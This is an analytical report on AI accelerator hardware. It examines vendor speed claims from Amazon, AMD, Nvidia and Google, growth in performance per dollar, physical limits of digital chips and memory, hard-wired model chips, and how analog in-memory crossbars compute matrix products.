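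Amazon has raised its target for Trainium4 from six times Trainium3's 4-bit performance to ten times. Trainium3 is a low baseline at 4 bits because it has the same peak rate at 4 bits as at 8, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's original target at 8 bits was only a threefold gain. If the ratio between the two gains holds, the 8-bit gain will now be fivefold. Amazon expects energy efficiency only to double, so much of the extra speed would have to come from higher power consumption.

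The gain from Trainium3SR is more relevant to chatbot users because Amazon measured it in tokens per second. Ordinary Trainium3 chips process the prompt, and Trainium3SR chips generate the reply using on-chip SRAM. Hardwareluxx reports more than 400 tokens per second for Amazon's Ergo model on Trainium3 alone, and up to 2,200 with both types of chip.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, the rack of Groq 3 chips, uses the same approach. Its total bandwidth is about 38,000 trillion bytes per second, close to the 41,000 trillion of Amazon's Trainium3SR system. Amazon's system has 512 GB of memory, four times as much as Nvidia's, so it can hold larger models. The published figures don't include a price for either machine.

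Nvidia's main new GPU, Rubin, is less specialised. Tom's Hardware reports that it reaches 50 PFLOPS for 4-bit inference and has a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, 2.75 times the B200's. AMD's MI455X reaches 40 PFLOPS. Both have much higher peak rates than any single TPU, and even the two-chip 8i Max would reach only about 20 PFLOPS. A lower peak rate matters less to Google if its chips are cheaper, so price is the more useful comparison.

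### AMD's thousandfold claim

In January 2026, AMD announced that its MI500 GPUs were on track for "up to a 1,000x increase in AI performance" over the MI300X of 2023. A thousandfold gain in four years would mean growth of more than 460% a year. The comparison in the main text of the press release is between GPUs.

A footnote describes a different comparison, in which AMD's engineers divided the projected peak performance of an "AI Rack" of MI500 GPUs by the peak performance of an "MI300X platform". AMD uses the latter name for a board with eight MI300X GPUs, so the comparison is probably between a full rack and an eight-GPU machine. The footnote doesn't confirm that the platform has eight GPUs, and it doesn't give the size of the new rack or the number formats.

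The speed-up needed from each GPU depends heavily on how many GPUs the rack holds. A rack of 72, like Nvidia's current ones, has nine times as many GPUs as the older machine, so each would need to be 111 times as fast. A rack of 256 would have 32 times as many, so each would need to be 31 times as fast.

The larger rack seems more realistic, judging by AMD's intermediate product, the MI455X. An MI300X performs about 2.6 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. The MI455X performs 40 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, which makes it 15 times as fast, partly because of the smaller number format. The MI500 would have to double the MI455X's speed to reach 31 times the MI300X's, and doubling is an ordinary step between generations. It would have to be seven times as fast as the MI455X to reach 111 times. AMD could also get closer to a thousand by using the MI300X's slower 16-bit rate as the baseline.

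The claim therefore isn't evidence that a single chip will improve a thousandfold. It also leaves out that a rack of GPUs costs far more and uses far more power than one board.

According to ServeTheHome, Google said at Hot Chips that TPU performance had risen a million-fold. One TPU 8t has about 137 times the peak rate of the first TPU, and a full group of 9,600 has 1.3 million times the first TPU's rate. Google may well have got its figure by comparing a full group with a single first-generation chip. The gain per chip is about 56% a year over eleven years, including the change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

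### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimated the sales and prices of 24 accelerators and calculated the peak performance buyers received per dollar in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Bigger racks can't inflate this measure. The prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover only the accelerator, not the rest of the server.

Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that does 1,000 TOPS at 8 bits gets the same score as one that does 2,000 TOPS at 4 bits. This removes most of the apparent progress that comes from using shorter formats.

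By this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At a steady 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes ln(10) ÷ ln(1.49) = 2.303 ÷ 0.399 ≈ 5.8 years. A thousandfold gain takes three times as long, because it is three successive tenfold gains.

| Growth per year | Doubling | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | 22 years |
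| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 66% | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 14 years |

Progress was uneven, however. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when most of the money went on Nvidia's H100 and its close variants. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A tenfold gain would take about 40 years at the first rate and just over three at the second.

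The series covers only one complete change of generation, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about future growth. The fitted rate also depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, which works out to 40% a year if only those two quarters are used.

A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also comes to 49% a year over nine years. Performance per dollar rose less than speed because the GB300, though 200 times as fast as the P100 by Epoch's measure, costs 5.5 times as much.

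Google has claimed a faster pace for its own machines. The Next Platform (2023) reported a 100-fold improvement in performance per total cost of ownership, which includes running costs, about ten years after the TPU project began. That would be 58% a year. But the first cause listed is the introduction of specialised matrix hardware, which Google can't repeat. The list also includes high-bandwidth memory, which gave ten times the bandwidth, and liquid cooling.

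The waiting times in the table apply to peak arithmetic. A buyer who can also switch from 8-bit to 4-bit models gets one extra doubling, which shortens the wait by about 1.7 years. Decoding for a single user depends on memory bandwidth, which Epoch's measure does not include.

### Google's apparent price advantage

The chip with the highest performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025 is an older Google design, the TPU v6e. It delivers 5.88 times as much per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much. On paper, the TPU's figure is 2.5 times the GB300's, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the average rate.

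The two prices measure different things. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself or rents them out, so Epoch estimates what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This estimate includes the partners' profit but not any markup Google might charge an outside buyer. Epoch acknowledges that the method favours Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

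If Nvidia's production cost were 40% of its price, the GB300's score at cost would be 2.33 ÷ 0.4 = 5.8, almost the same as the TPU's. Nvidia has reported company-wide gross margins above 70% in recent years. At a margin of 70%, the score would be 2.33 ÷ 0.3 = 7.8, and the GB300 would be ahead. The margin on this particular chip may differ, but the TPU's lead could easily be due to a difference in accounting rather than a better chip.

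Google gets more computing for its money by designing its own chips. But a company can stop paying Nvidia's margin only once, so this saving can't drive continued growth. Google Cloud still plans to rent out machines based on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new platform, because its customers have different needs.

A fairer comparison may soon be possible. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), Google says it has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets some of them install the chips in their own data centres. Prices from direct sales to outside buyers would be possible to compare with Nvidia's, but Epoch's figures don't yet include such sales.

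## How much further digital chips can go

At 49% a year, performance per dollar would grow a thousandfold in 17 years, if digital chips can improve that much. Smaller transistors, better designs, more efficient switching and faster memory could all still contribute, and researchers have estimated how much improvement remains in each.

### Smaller transistors

A new process node used to make transistors smaller, faster, cheaper and more efficient all at once. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what the recent nodes have delivered, with all values relative to 12 nm:

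| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The step from 5 nm to 3 nm makes a transistor about a third smaller but only 4% cheaper, and it doesn't reduce its power use. Because area has shrunk faster than power, a die full of 3 nm transistors would draw about three times as much power as a 12 nm die of the same size.

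To find out what this does for neural networks, the article divides running time into three shares. One is arithmetic, another is waiting for memory bandwidth, and the third is latency, meaning the delays in small or irregular steps that keep neither the arithmetic units nor the memory busy. Each share shrinks by its own factor:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory gain + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + latency share ÷ latency gain)**

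On a die of about 800 square millimetres, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic units, and each can run 2.17 times as fast. Arithmetic therefore becomes 14.5 times faster. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because a manufacturer can attach the same memory to a chip from either process. The gain in latency is uncertain, and a middling assumption is the square root of 6.7, or 2.6. If a language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on latency, the result is:

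1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 1 ÷ 0.34 = 2.9

The article's best case is a factor of 2.9, compared with the factor of 8 that people traditionally expect from Moore's law. For the move from 7 nm to 3 nm, its best case is a factor of 1.45.

The 64% share looks like the wrong input, because it comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip and the formula requires the shares on the older chip. The article also reports measurements of BERT, an early Google language model, on Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip. The shares there were 72% arithmetic, 25% memory and 3% latency. With these shares the formula gives 3.2, so the mistake makes little difference.

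The assumption of fixed bandwidth matters much more. Most of the time remaining in the calculation is spent on memory, so the 2.9-fold speed-up depends more on memory than on transistors. A job that spends 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on memory would speed up 6.2 times. Training and prefill can come close to that, although the chip would need a lot more power.

Future nodes may bring smaller gains. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap, cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 nm on the "3 nm" process to 38 nm in 2037, and that the supply voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, this energy will fall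 by a factor of (48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² = 1.7 by 2037. Manufacturers also plan to stack transistors, which would fit more of them on a die without making each one more efficient.

### Better designs on old processes

*Defying Moore* has a more hopeful finding about design. It describes an accelerator called Galileo, made on the old 12 nm process, that would beat Nvidia's newer chips. Galileo is a grid of simple cores, without the large register files that a GPU uses to juggle thousands of threads. A core that holds data sends it straight to the cores that need it, so they don't have to request it. The article compares two versions with the A100 and the H100 on the MLPerf benchmarks:

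| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit rate, TFLOPS | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power, watts | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Relative inference speed | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Relative training speed | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Relative work per watt, inference | 7 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |

The G7 has about the same peak rate as the A100, so its lead comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. The G5 leads by less, because a 12 nm die of the largest printable size can't match the H100's peak rate. The G5 loses to the H100 at training BERT, for which Nvidia had switched to 8-bit numbers.

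Nobody has manufactured Galileo, so its results come from a simulation, while the GPU results come from real machines. The comparison also uses the slower 350-watt version of the H100 rather than the 700-watt one.

The efficiency figures are especially uncertain. A chip that is 1.4 times as fast at the same rated power should do 1.4 times as much work per watt, but the article gets 3.8 by modelling the energy of each operation. Making the G5 on a 5 nm process would cut its power to 43%. That would raise its lead in work per watt to almost ninefold if the 3.8 is right, but only to about threefold if the figure based on rated power is right. Dally's claim that GPUs with tensor cores can match dedicated accelerators implies an even smaller lead, and it would take a working chip to settle the question.

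### The accelerator wall

A chip can improve because it has more and better transistors or because its designers use them better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two effects. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to build a model that predicts a chip's physical potential from its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided the actual gain by the gain in potential and called the result the chip specialisation return.

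Bitcoin mining chips are a simple example because they compute one fixed function over and over. Between the first custom mining chips and those of 2016, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, so the designers contributed a factor of about 1.7 (510 ÷ 307).

Fuchs and Wentzlaff then estimated how much each kind of chip could still improve on a 5 nm process, which they expected to be the last. They plotted performance against physical potential and drew two curves along the best chips. A logarithmic curve gives the low projection for speed, and a straight line gives the high one.

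| Application | Type of chip | Speed gain so far | Specialisation return | Further speed gain | Further efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | Custom | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Game graphics | GPU | 16× | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition | FPGA | 22.5× | Up to 6 | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | Custom | 600× | About 2 | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

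(An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. A return below 1 means that performance grew more slowly than the physical resources.)

The largest single improvement in Bitcoin mining came when miners replaced general processors with custom chips, which are about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the original CPU. After that, gains came mostly from better transistors. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe this as a paradox of accelerators in general. Engineers build accelerators for applications that are important, stable and highly parallel, but they soon run out of new ways to arrange the hardware for those same applications.

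The evidence on neural networks is the weakest part of the study. It covers only about four years of FPGA designs for two image-recognition networks, and the specialisation return was still rising as researchers found better methods. Manufacturers have moved beyond 5 nm since the study was published.

A rough version of the same calculation for Nvidia's GPUs supports the general idea, though. From the V100 to the H100, the 16-bit peak rate rose 7.9-fold and the number of transistors 3.8-fold, from 21 billion to 80 billion. Each transistor therefore contributed 2.1 times as much, partly because of a faster clock. Comparing the H100's 8-bit rate with the V100's 16-bit rate doubles the gain per transistor to about 4.2-fold. At least half of that improvement came from shorter numbers, a kind of gain that soon runs out.

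### The energy of one operation

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary digital logic, because its gates discard information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out from the 0 which pair went in. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the factor ln 2.)

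Real transistors can't get that low. Ho and colleagues assume that a transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much energy to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, and today's circuits turn nearly all of the stored energy into heat each time they switch. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the lowest energy of one 4-bit operation as:

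**energy = heat per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²**

The estimate covers CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips. The table gives the ranges estimated to be possible for a chip designed entirely for efficiency, with the geometric mean of each range's lowest and highest values (the square root of their product).

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
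|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance, picofarads per metre | 20 | 200 | 63 |
| Average wire length, nm | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, volts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The 30 switches come from a textbook circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. The 3,000 comes from allowing for ten times as many transistors, to cover control and other overhead, and counting all of them as switching.

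With the middle values, the switches use 52 attojoules (an attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule) and the wires use 55. The total of 107 attojoules corresponds to 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because in many combinations the switch energy and the wire energy are far apart.

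The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues convert the 4-bit limit to 16 bits by dividing it by 16, because a 16-bit multiplication involves 16 times as many one-bit products as a 4-bit one. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of gains from about 40 to 1,000 times. If the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that the energy limit allows more than a thousandfold gain.

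Past progress suggests that further efficiency gains would come slowly. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit precision doubled about every 2.7 years over a 15-year period. At that rate, a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take about 21 years.

Dividing by 16 also leaves out the energy needed to move numbers around. The B200 is only four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so it performs about 9 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule, or about 1/520 of the 4-bit limit. Part of that gap exists because moving numbers uses up much of the energy that shorter multiplications save, and designers would have to solve that problem before they could close the gap.

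The estimate also leaves out external memory, because Ho and colleagues count only the wires around the arithmetic unit. Reading a bit from HBM4 takes about 3 picojoules, by Ma and Patterson's figures. A 4-bit weight therefore takes 12 picojoules to fetch, and in single-user decode the chip uses it for only two operations. That is 6 picojoules per operation, almost 30,000 times the theoretical minimum for the arithmetic.

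The limit applies only to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, computing inside memory, optical connections and reversible logic, a design that would recover most of the stored energy instead of releasing it as heat.

Hardware still costs much more than electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years at $3,000. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore improve performance per dollar without greater energy efficiency. But if chips became ten times cheaper, electricity would cost as much as the hardware, and the energy limit would begin to affect prices.

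### Why memory lags behind

Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the connections to ordinary memory run along its edges. If engineers halve the width and height of every circuit, they can fit four times as many multipliers on the same die, but its edges stay the same length. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to grow faster than memory bandwidth. In Google's TPUs, the peak 16-bit rate rose 50-fold from the second generation in 2017 to Ironwood in 2025, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold.

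High-bandwidth memory helps by stacking memory dies and using very wide connections. In Ma and Patterson's list of its generations from 2013 to 2026, the bandwidth of a stack rose from 128 to 2,048 GB per second, or about 24% a year, because the number of data pins doubled and each pin became eight times as fast. GPU makers also went from four stacks per chip to eight. Further progress will be harder, since the density of memory dies is growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years.

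A chip can avoid external memory by keeping everything in SRAM, as Nvidia's Groq 3 does with its half gigabyte. Ma and Patterson consider this insufficient on its own, because Groq and Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized chips, both began with SRAM-only designs and had to add external memory when language models became too large for them. SRAM cells have also shrunk less than logic on recent manufacturing processes, so each new process increases capacity only modestly.

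Ma and Patterson propose several other ways to improve memory:

| Approach | Expected gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks of flash memory | 10× the capacity at similar bandwidth | Slow to start reading, and wears out with repeated writing |
| Processors inside memory dies | 5–10× the bandwidth per watt | Software must split the model into pieces of 32–64 MB |
| Processors on separate dies close to the memory | 2–5× the bandwidth per watt | Heat, if the dies are stacked |

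Flash suits weights, which don't change during inference, but not the KV cache, which the chip writes to with every token. Using flash wouldn't make single-user decode faster, because the bandwidth stays the same. It could reduce the number of chips a large model needs, and therefore the time spent passing data between them.

When memory and logic are stacked, vertical wires can connect the two dies across their whole faces instead of only at the edges, so data travels a shorter distance over many more wires. The simplest version puts arithmetic units in the bottom die of an existing memory stack, which cuts power by a factor of two to three but leaves bandwidth unchanged. A custom design with more vertical wires would also increase bandwidth.

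A stack is harder to cool than separate dies because it has less surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. That would make the chip worse at training and prefill. Their figures are rough estimates of what research could achieve, and the upper end amounts to a single tenfold gain.

### Shorter numbers and models fixed in silicon

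A larger digital gain could come from number formats below 4 bits, which Dally expects in future GPUs. Judging by the step from 8 bits to 4, going from 4 to 2 would roughly double the speed. Logarithmic numbers might make each bit slightly more useful.

Digital chips can gain more speed by giving up flexibility. The start-up Etched has designed a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, though it can still load different weights. Another start-up, Taalas, goes further with its HC1 chip, which permanently contains one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The wiring in such a chip represents the weights, so the chip doesn't need to fetch them from memory. A multiplier for a fixed weight can also be simple. To multiply by 5, for instance, a circuit can shift the input's bits by two places, which multiplies it by 4, and then add the original input.

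The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimetre die, made on a 6 nm process. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, with prompts and replies of 1,000 tokens each. The table compares this with two other specialised machines running the same model, using figures from Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter post, and adds a theoretical maximum for the B200. That maximum follows from the time rule, with 4.5 bits per weight and a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second.

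| System | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia B200, theoretical maximum | about 1,800 |
| Groq | about 600 |

Taalas tested its own chip, and Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* presents the speed as the manufacturer's claim. The newsletter's author, who has worked for Taalas as a contractor, confirms that the chip is real and links to a public demonstration. The speed of the chip's closest rival, from Cerebras, is well documented. Willison (2024) recorded 1,833 tokens per second from Cerebras's own demonstration in his blog post *28th August 2024*. The HC1's roughly eight- or ninefold lead over Cerebras therefore seems credible.

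The HC1 is fast because its arithmetic doesn't have to wait for weights. At 17,000 tokens per second and about 16 billion operations per token, it performs only 272 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of the H100's 16-bit peak rate. With enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 could in principle produce 62,000 tokens per second in total, although each user would wait much longer for a token. The HC1's advantage is therefore the speed of a single reply, and a company that mainly cares about total output would gain less.

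The cost and energy comparisons are harder to check. CNX Software (2026), a technology news site, says the HC1 is about 10 times faster than the Cerebras chip, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taken literally, the speed and power figures imply that the HC1 uses a hundredth of the energy per token. But if the Cerebras machine serves several users at once, as a commercial service normally would, it uses less energy per token than these figures imply.

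The owner of an HC1 can't replace its model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a better one, and that model was already about a year and a half old when the chip appeared. The HC1 does support different context lengths and low-rank adapters, small extra tables of weights that modify a model's behaviour. Analog chips with fixed weights would involve the same trade-off.

Taalas also stores the weights in three to six bits, which Kaitchup says clearly harms the model's output, though later versions might do better. Model size is another obstacle, because the HC1 uses between six and seven transistors for each of its 8 billion weights. At the same density, a 70-billion-weight model would need nine such chips, and a trillion-weight model would need about 125.

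Long conversations bring back the memory problem, because the KV cache differs for every user and can't be wired into the chip. A 16-bit cache takes about 0.27 GB for the 2,000 tokens in Taalas's test, but 17.2 GB for 128,000 tokens, which is far more than fits on one die.

### An estimate of the remaining gain

The table combines low and high estimates of how much digital designs can still improve on a current GPU that uses 4-bit numbers. The choice of factors and the products are this report's own. One pair of columns covers arithmetic per watt, which matters most for training and prefill, and the other covers weights read per joule, which matters most for single-user decode.

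| Source of gain | Arithmetic per watt, low | Arithmetic per watt, high | Weights read per joule, low | Weights read per joule, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.7 | 3 | | |
| Formats below 4 bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Better design | 1.1 | 9 | | |
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Processors close to memory | | | 2 | 5 |
| Product | 1.9 | 108 | 2 | 9 |

The low figure for manufacturing comes from the industry's roadmap, and the high one assumes a repeat of Nvidia's gain between 2012 and 2024. For design, the low figure assumes chips can eliminate the instruction overhead that Dally still sees in GPUs. The high figure assumes that Galileo achieves its simulated efficiency and that the design moves to a newer process. It also has to cover any savings from logarithmic numbers and more efficient data movement. This is much more generous than the earlier 27-fold estimate based on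 Dally's factors, even though that estimate assumed one-bit numbers.

The table omits several factors to avoid counting a gain twice. One is the 207-fold energy limit, because chips would approach it through better manufacturing and design, which the table already includes. Sparsity adds nothing to the memory columns if weights have only 2 bits. Four such weights take 8 bits, and the two that remain after pruning also take 8 bits, including the bits that store their positions. The table also omits extra dies because they need extra silicon and power.

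The gain from hard-wiring a model can't be multiplied by the figures in the memory columns either, because hard-wiring eliminates the reading of weights that those columns measure. For one user and one small, fixed model, it has already produced a nearly tenfold gain over the best a B200 could do.

Even the high estimate for arithmetic falls short of a thousandfold gain by a factor of nine, and it requires every factor to turn out well. Without the change in format, the gain is 54-fold, which would take about 15 years at the past rate of one doubling every 2.7 years.

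## How an analog circuit multiplies a matrix

In analog in-memory computing, the memory cell that stores a weight also multiplies by it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the weight. The cell acts as an adjustable resistor. Its conductance, meaning how easily it passes current, represents the weight, and the voltage across it represents the input. Ohm's law then gives the product:

**current = voltage × conductance**

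A conductance of one microsiemens passes one microampere per volt. A cell of 50 microsiemens with 0.2 volts across it therefore passes 10 microamperes, and a cell of 20 microsiemens with 0.1 volts across it passes 2. If both cells feed the same wire, the wire carries 12 microamperes, because all the current that flows into a junction has to flow out (Kirchhoff's current law). This current equals 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 20, so the circuit computes the sum of the products without a multiplier or an adder.

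### From one wire to a tile

A grid of such cells, called a crossbar, can compute a whole layer. Each input has its own row wire, each output has its own column wire, and a cell connects each row wire to each column wire where they cross. The idea goes back to Steinbuch in 1961, according to *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023).

Take the small layer from the first section, with inputs 4 and 5. Let 0.01 volts stand for one unit of input and 10 microsiemens for one unit of weight, so that 0.1 microamperes stands for one unit of output:

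| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.04 V | 20 µS passes 0.8 µA | 0 µS passes 0 µA |
| Row 2, 0.05 V | 10 µS passes 0.5 µA | 30 µS passes 1.5 µA |
| Current at the end of the column | 1.3 µA | 1.5 µA |

The currents stand for 13 and 15, the correct outputs, and all four multiplications happen at the same moment.

The rest of the chip is digital, so the crossbar needs converters. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column's current back into a number. A crossbar with its converters is called a tile.

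Many tiles keep the voltage fixed and vary how long it lasts. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tile of 512 × 512 weights that works this way. Suppose the voltage is 0.2 volts and the inputs are 100 and 50, at one nanosecond per unit. The 50-microsiemens cell passes 10 microamperes for 100 nanoseconds, and the 20-microsiemens cell passes 4 microamperes for 50 nanoseconds. Together they deliver 1.2 picocoulombs of charge, which is the earlier 12 in different units.

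The ADC measures that charge by counting. A copy of the column's current fills one small capacitor, then switches to another, and a digital counter goes up by one each time a capacitor is full. If a capacitor held 0.01 picocoulombs, the counter would reach 120.

### Negative numbers and extra bits

Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a weight as the difference between two cells. For a weight of −3, the chip sets the positive cell as close to zero as it can and the negative cell to 30 microsiemens. It then subtracts the negative column's reading from the positive column's. The positive and negative cells can sit in neighbouring columns or on separate tiles, as *AnalogNAS* (2023) notes.

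Inputs can be negative too. The IBM tile handles a negative input by reversing the current. It holds the column at 0.4 volts and applies 0.6 volts to the row for a positive input or 0.2 volts for a negative one. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a flash-memory tile from IBM and Micron that instead gives each input two rows, one for positive values and one for negative. The tile also uses two columns per weight, so each weight occupies four cells, two of which stay almost switched off.

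Timed pulses take longer as the inputs gain bits. A 7-bit input can be as large as 127, which needs a 127-nanosecond pulse. Luquin and colleagues also simulated a faster method that sends the input in two slices. For an input of 100, which is 12 × 8 + 4, the row gets a 12-nanosecond pulse and then a 4-nanosecond one, and each count from the first pulse is worth eight. The longest pulses are 15 and 7 nanoseconds, or 22 in total. The drawback is that a capacitor may be partly full when a slice ends. Narayanan and colleagues found that carrying this leftover charge into the next slice reduced the error.

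Weights can also be too precise for a single cell. A cell with 16 distinguishable levels holds four bits, so an 8-bit weight needs two cells. *HARP* (2026) describes this scheme, called bit slicing, for resistive memory. The weight 179, for example, is 11 × 16 + 3, so one cell stores 11 and a cell in another column stores 3. The chip reads both columns, multiplies the first result by 16 and adds the second. A matching pair of cells for negative values brings the total to four per weight, and every extra column needs another analog-to-digital conversion.

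### Ways to hold a weight

**Phase-change memory** uses an alloy, typically of germanium, antimony and tellurium, that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that uses it. A pulse of 700 microamperes for 125 nanoseconds melts part of the alloy, which cools too quickly to crystallise. A weaker, longer pulse lets the crystal grow back. The size of the glassy region sets the conductance. A single pulse rarely produces the target conductance, so the chip reads the cell after each pulse, adjusts the next one, and stops when it is close enough or has tried 30 times. The chip has four cells per weight, two for each sign, because sharing a weight between two cells makes it more accurate.

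Phase-change cells keep their state without power, but their conductance *G* drifts downwards with time *t*:

**G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^(−ν)**

The exponent ν depends on the cell. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, reduced it by adding a thin carbon film that carries much of the reading current past the glass. In one version of their cell, the median exponent was 0.006. With that exponent, the conductance would fall by about 5% between the first hour and the first year. They report exponents up to 20 times smaller than in conventional cells. With an exponent of 0.12, which is 20 times larger than 0.006, the conductance would fall by two-thirds over the same period.

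**Resistive memory (RRAM)** has a thin oxide layer between two electrodes. *Neuromorphic object localization using resistive memories and ultrasonic transducers* describes a cell with five nanometres of hafnium dioxide. Voltage pulses create or break a conducting filament of oxygen vacancies (places where an oxygen atom is missing). The chip again approaches the target in small steps, reading the cell after each one. RRAM uses less energy than phase-change memory but varies more from cell to cell and from one write to the next, according to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026).

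The same review reports more than ten years of retention for almost all of these memories. A cell that stores one bit can drift a long way before it is misread, so this figure is less reassuring for analog weights. In *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), researchers set RRAM cells to 35 levels, and ten minutes later the spreads of neighbouring levels overlapped by 9.6% on average.

**Flash memory** traps charge in an insulated part of a transistor, and the charge controls how much current the transistor passes. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) write their cells by firing energetic electrons into this part at 4.6 volts for 200 microseconds, over a thousand times as long as the phase-change pulse. They erase the cells with a higher voltage. The transistor passes a preset current instead of following Ohm's law,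 so the input has to be encoded as the length of a pulse.

Some of the charge leaks out. Brazzini and colleagues measured the leakage for 60 days at room temperature and simulated its effect on an image classifier that starts with 93.7% accuracy. With only the network's normalisation steps recalibrated, accuracy fell to 59.6%. Also adjusting the reading voltage to cancel the average leakage raised it to 91.4%. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, gives ten years as the standard retention of the flash cells that the company Aspinity uses to tune its analog circuits. Those cells don't do the multiplications, so the two claims aren't directly comparable.

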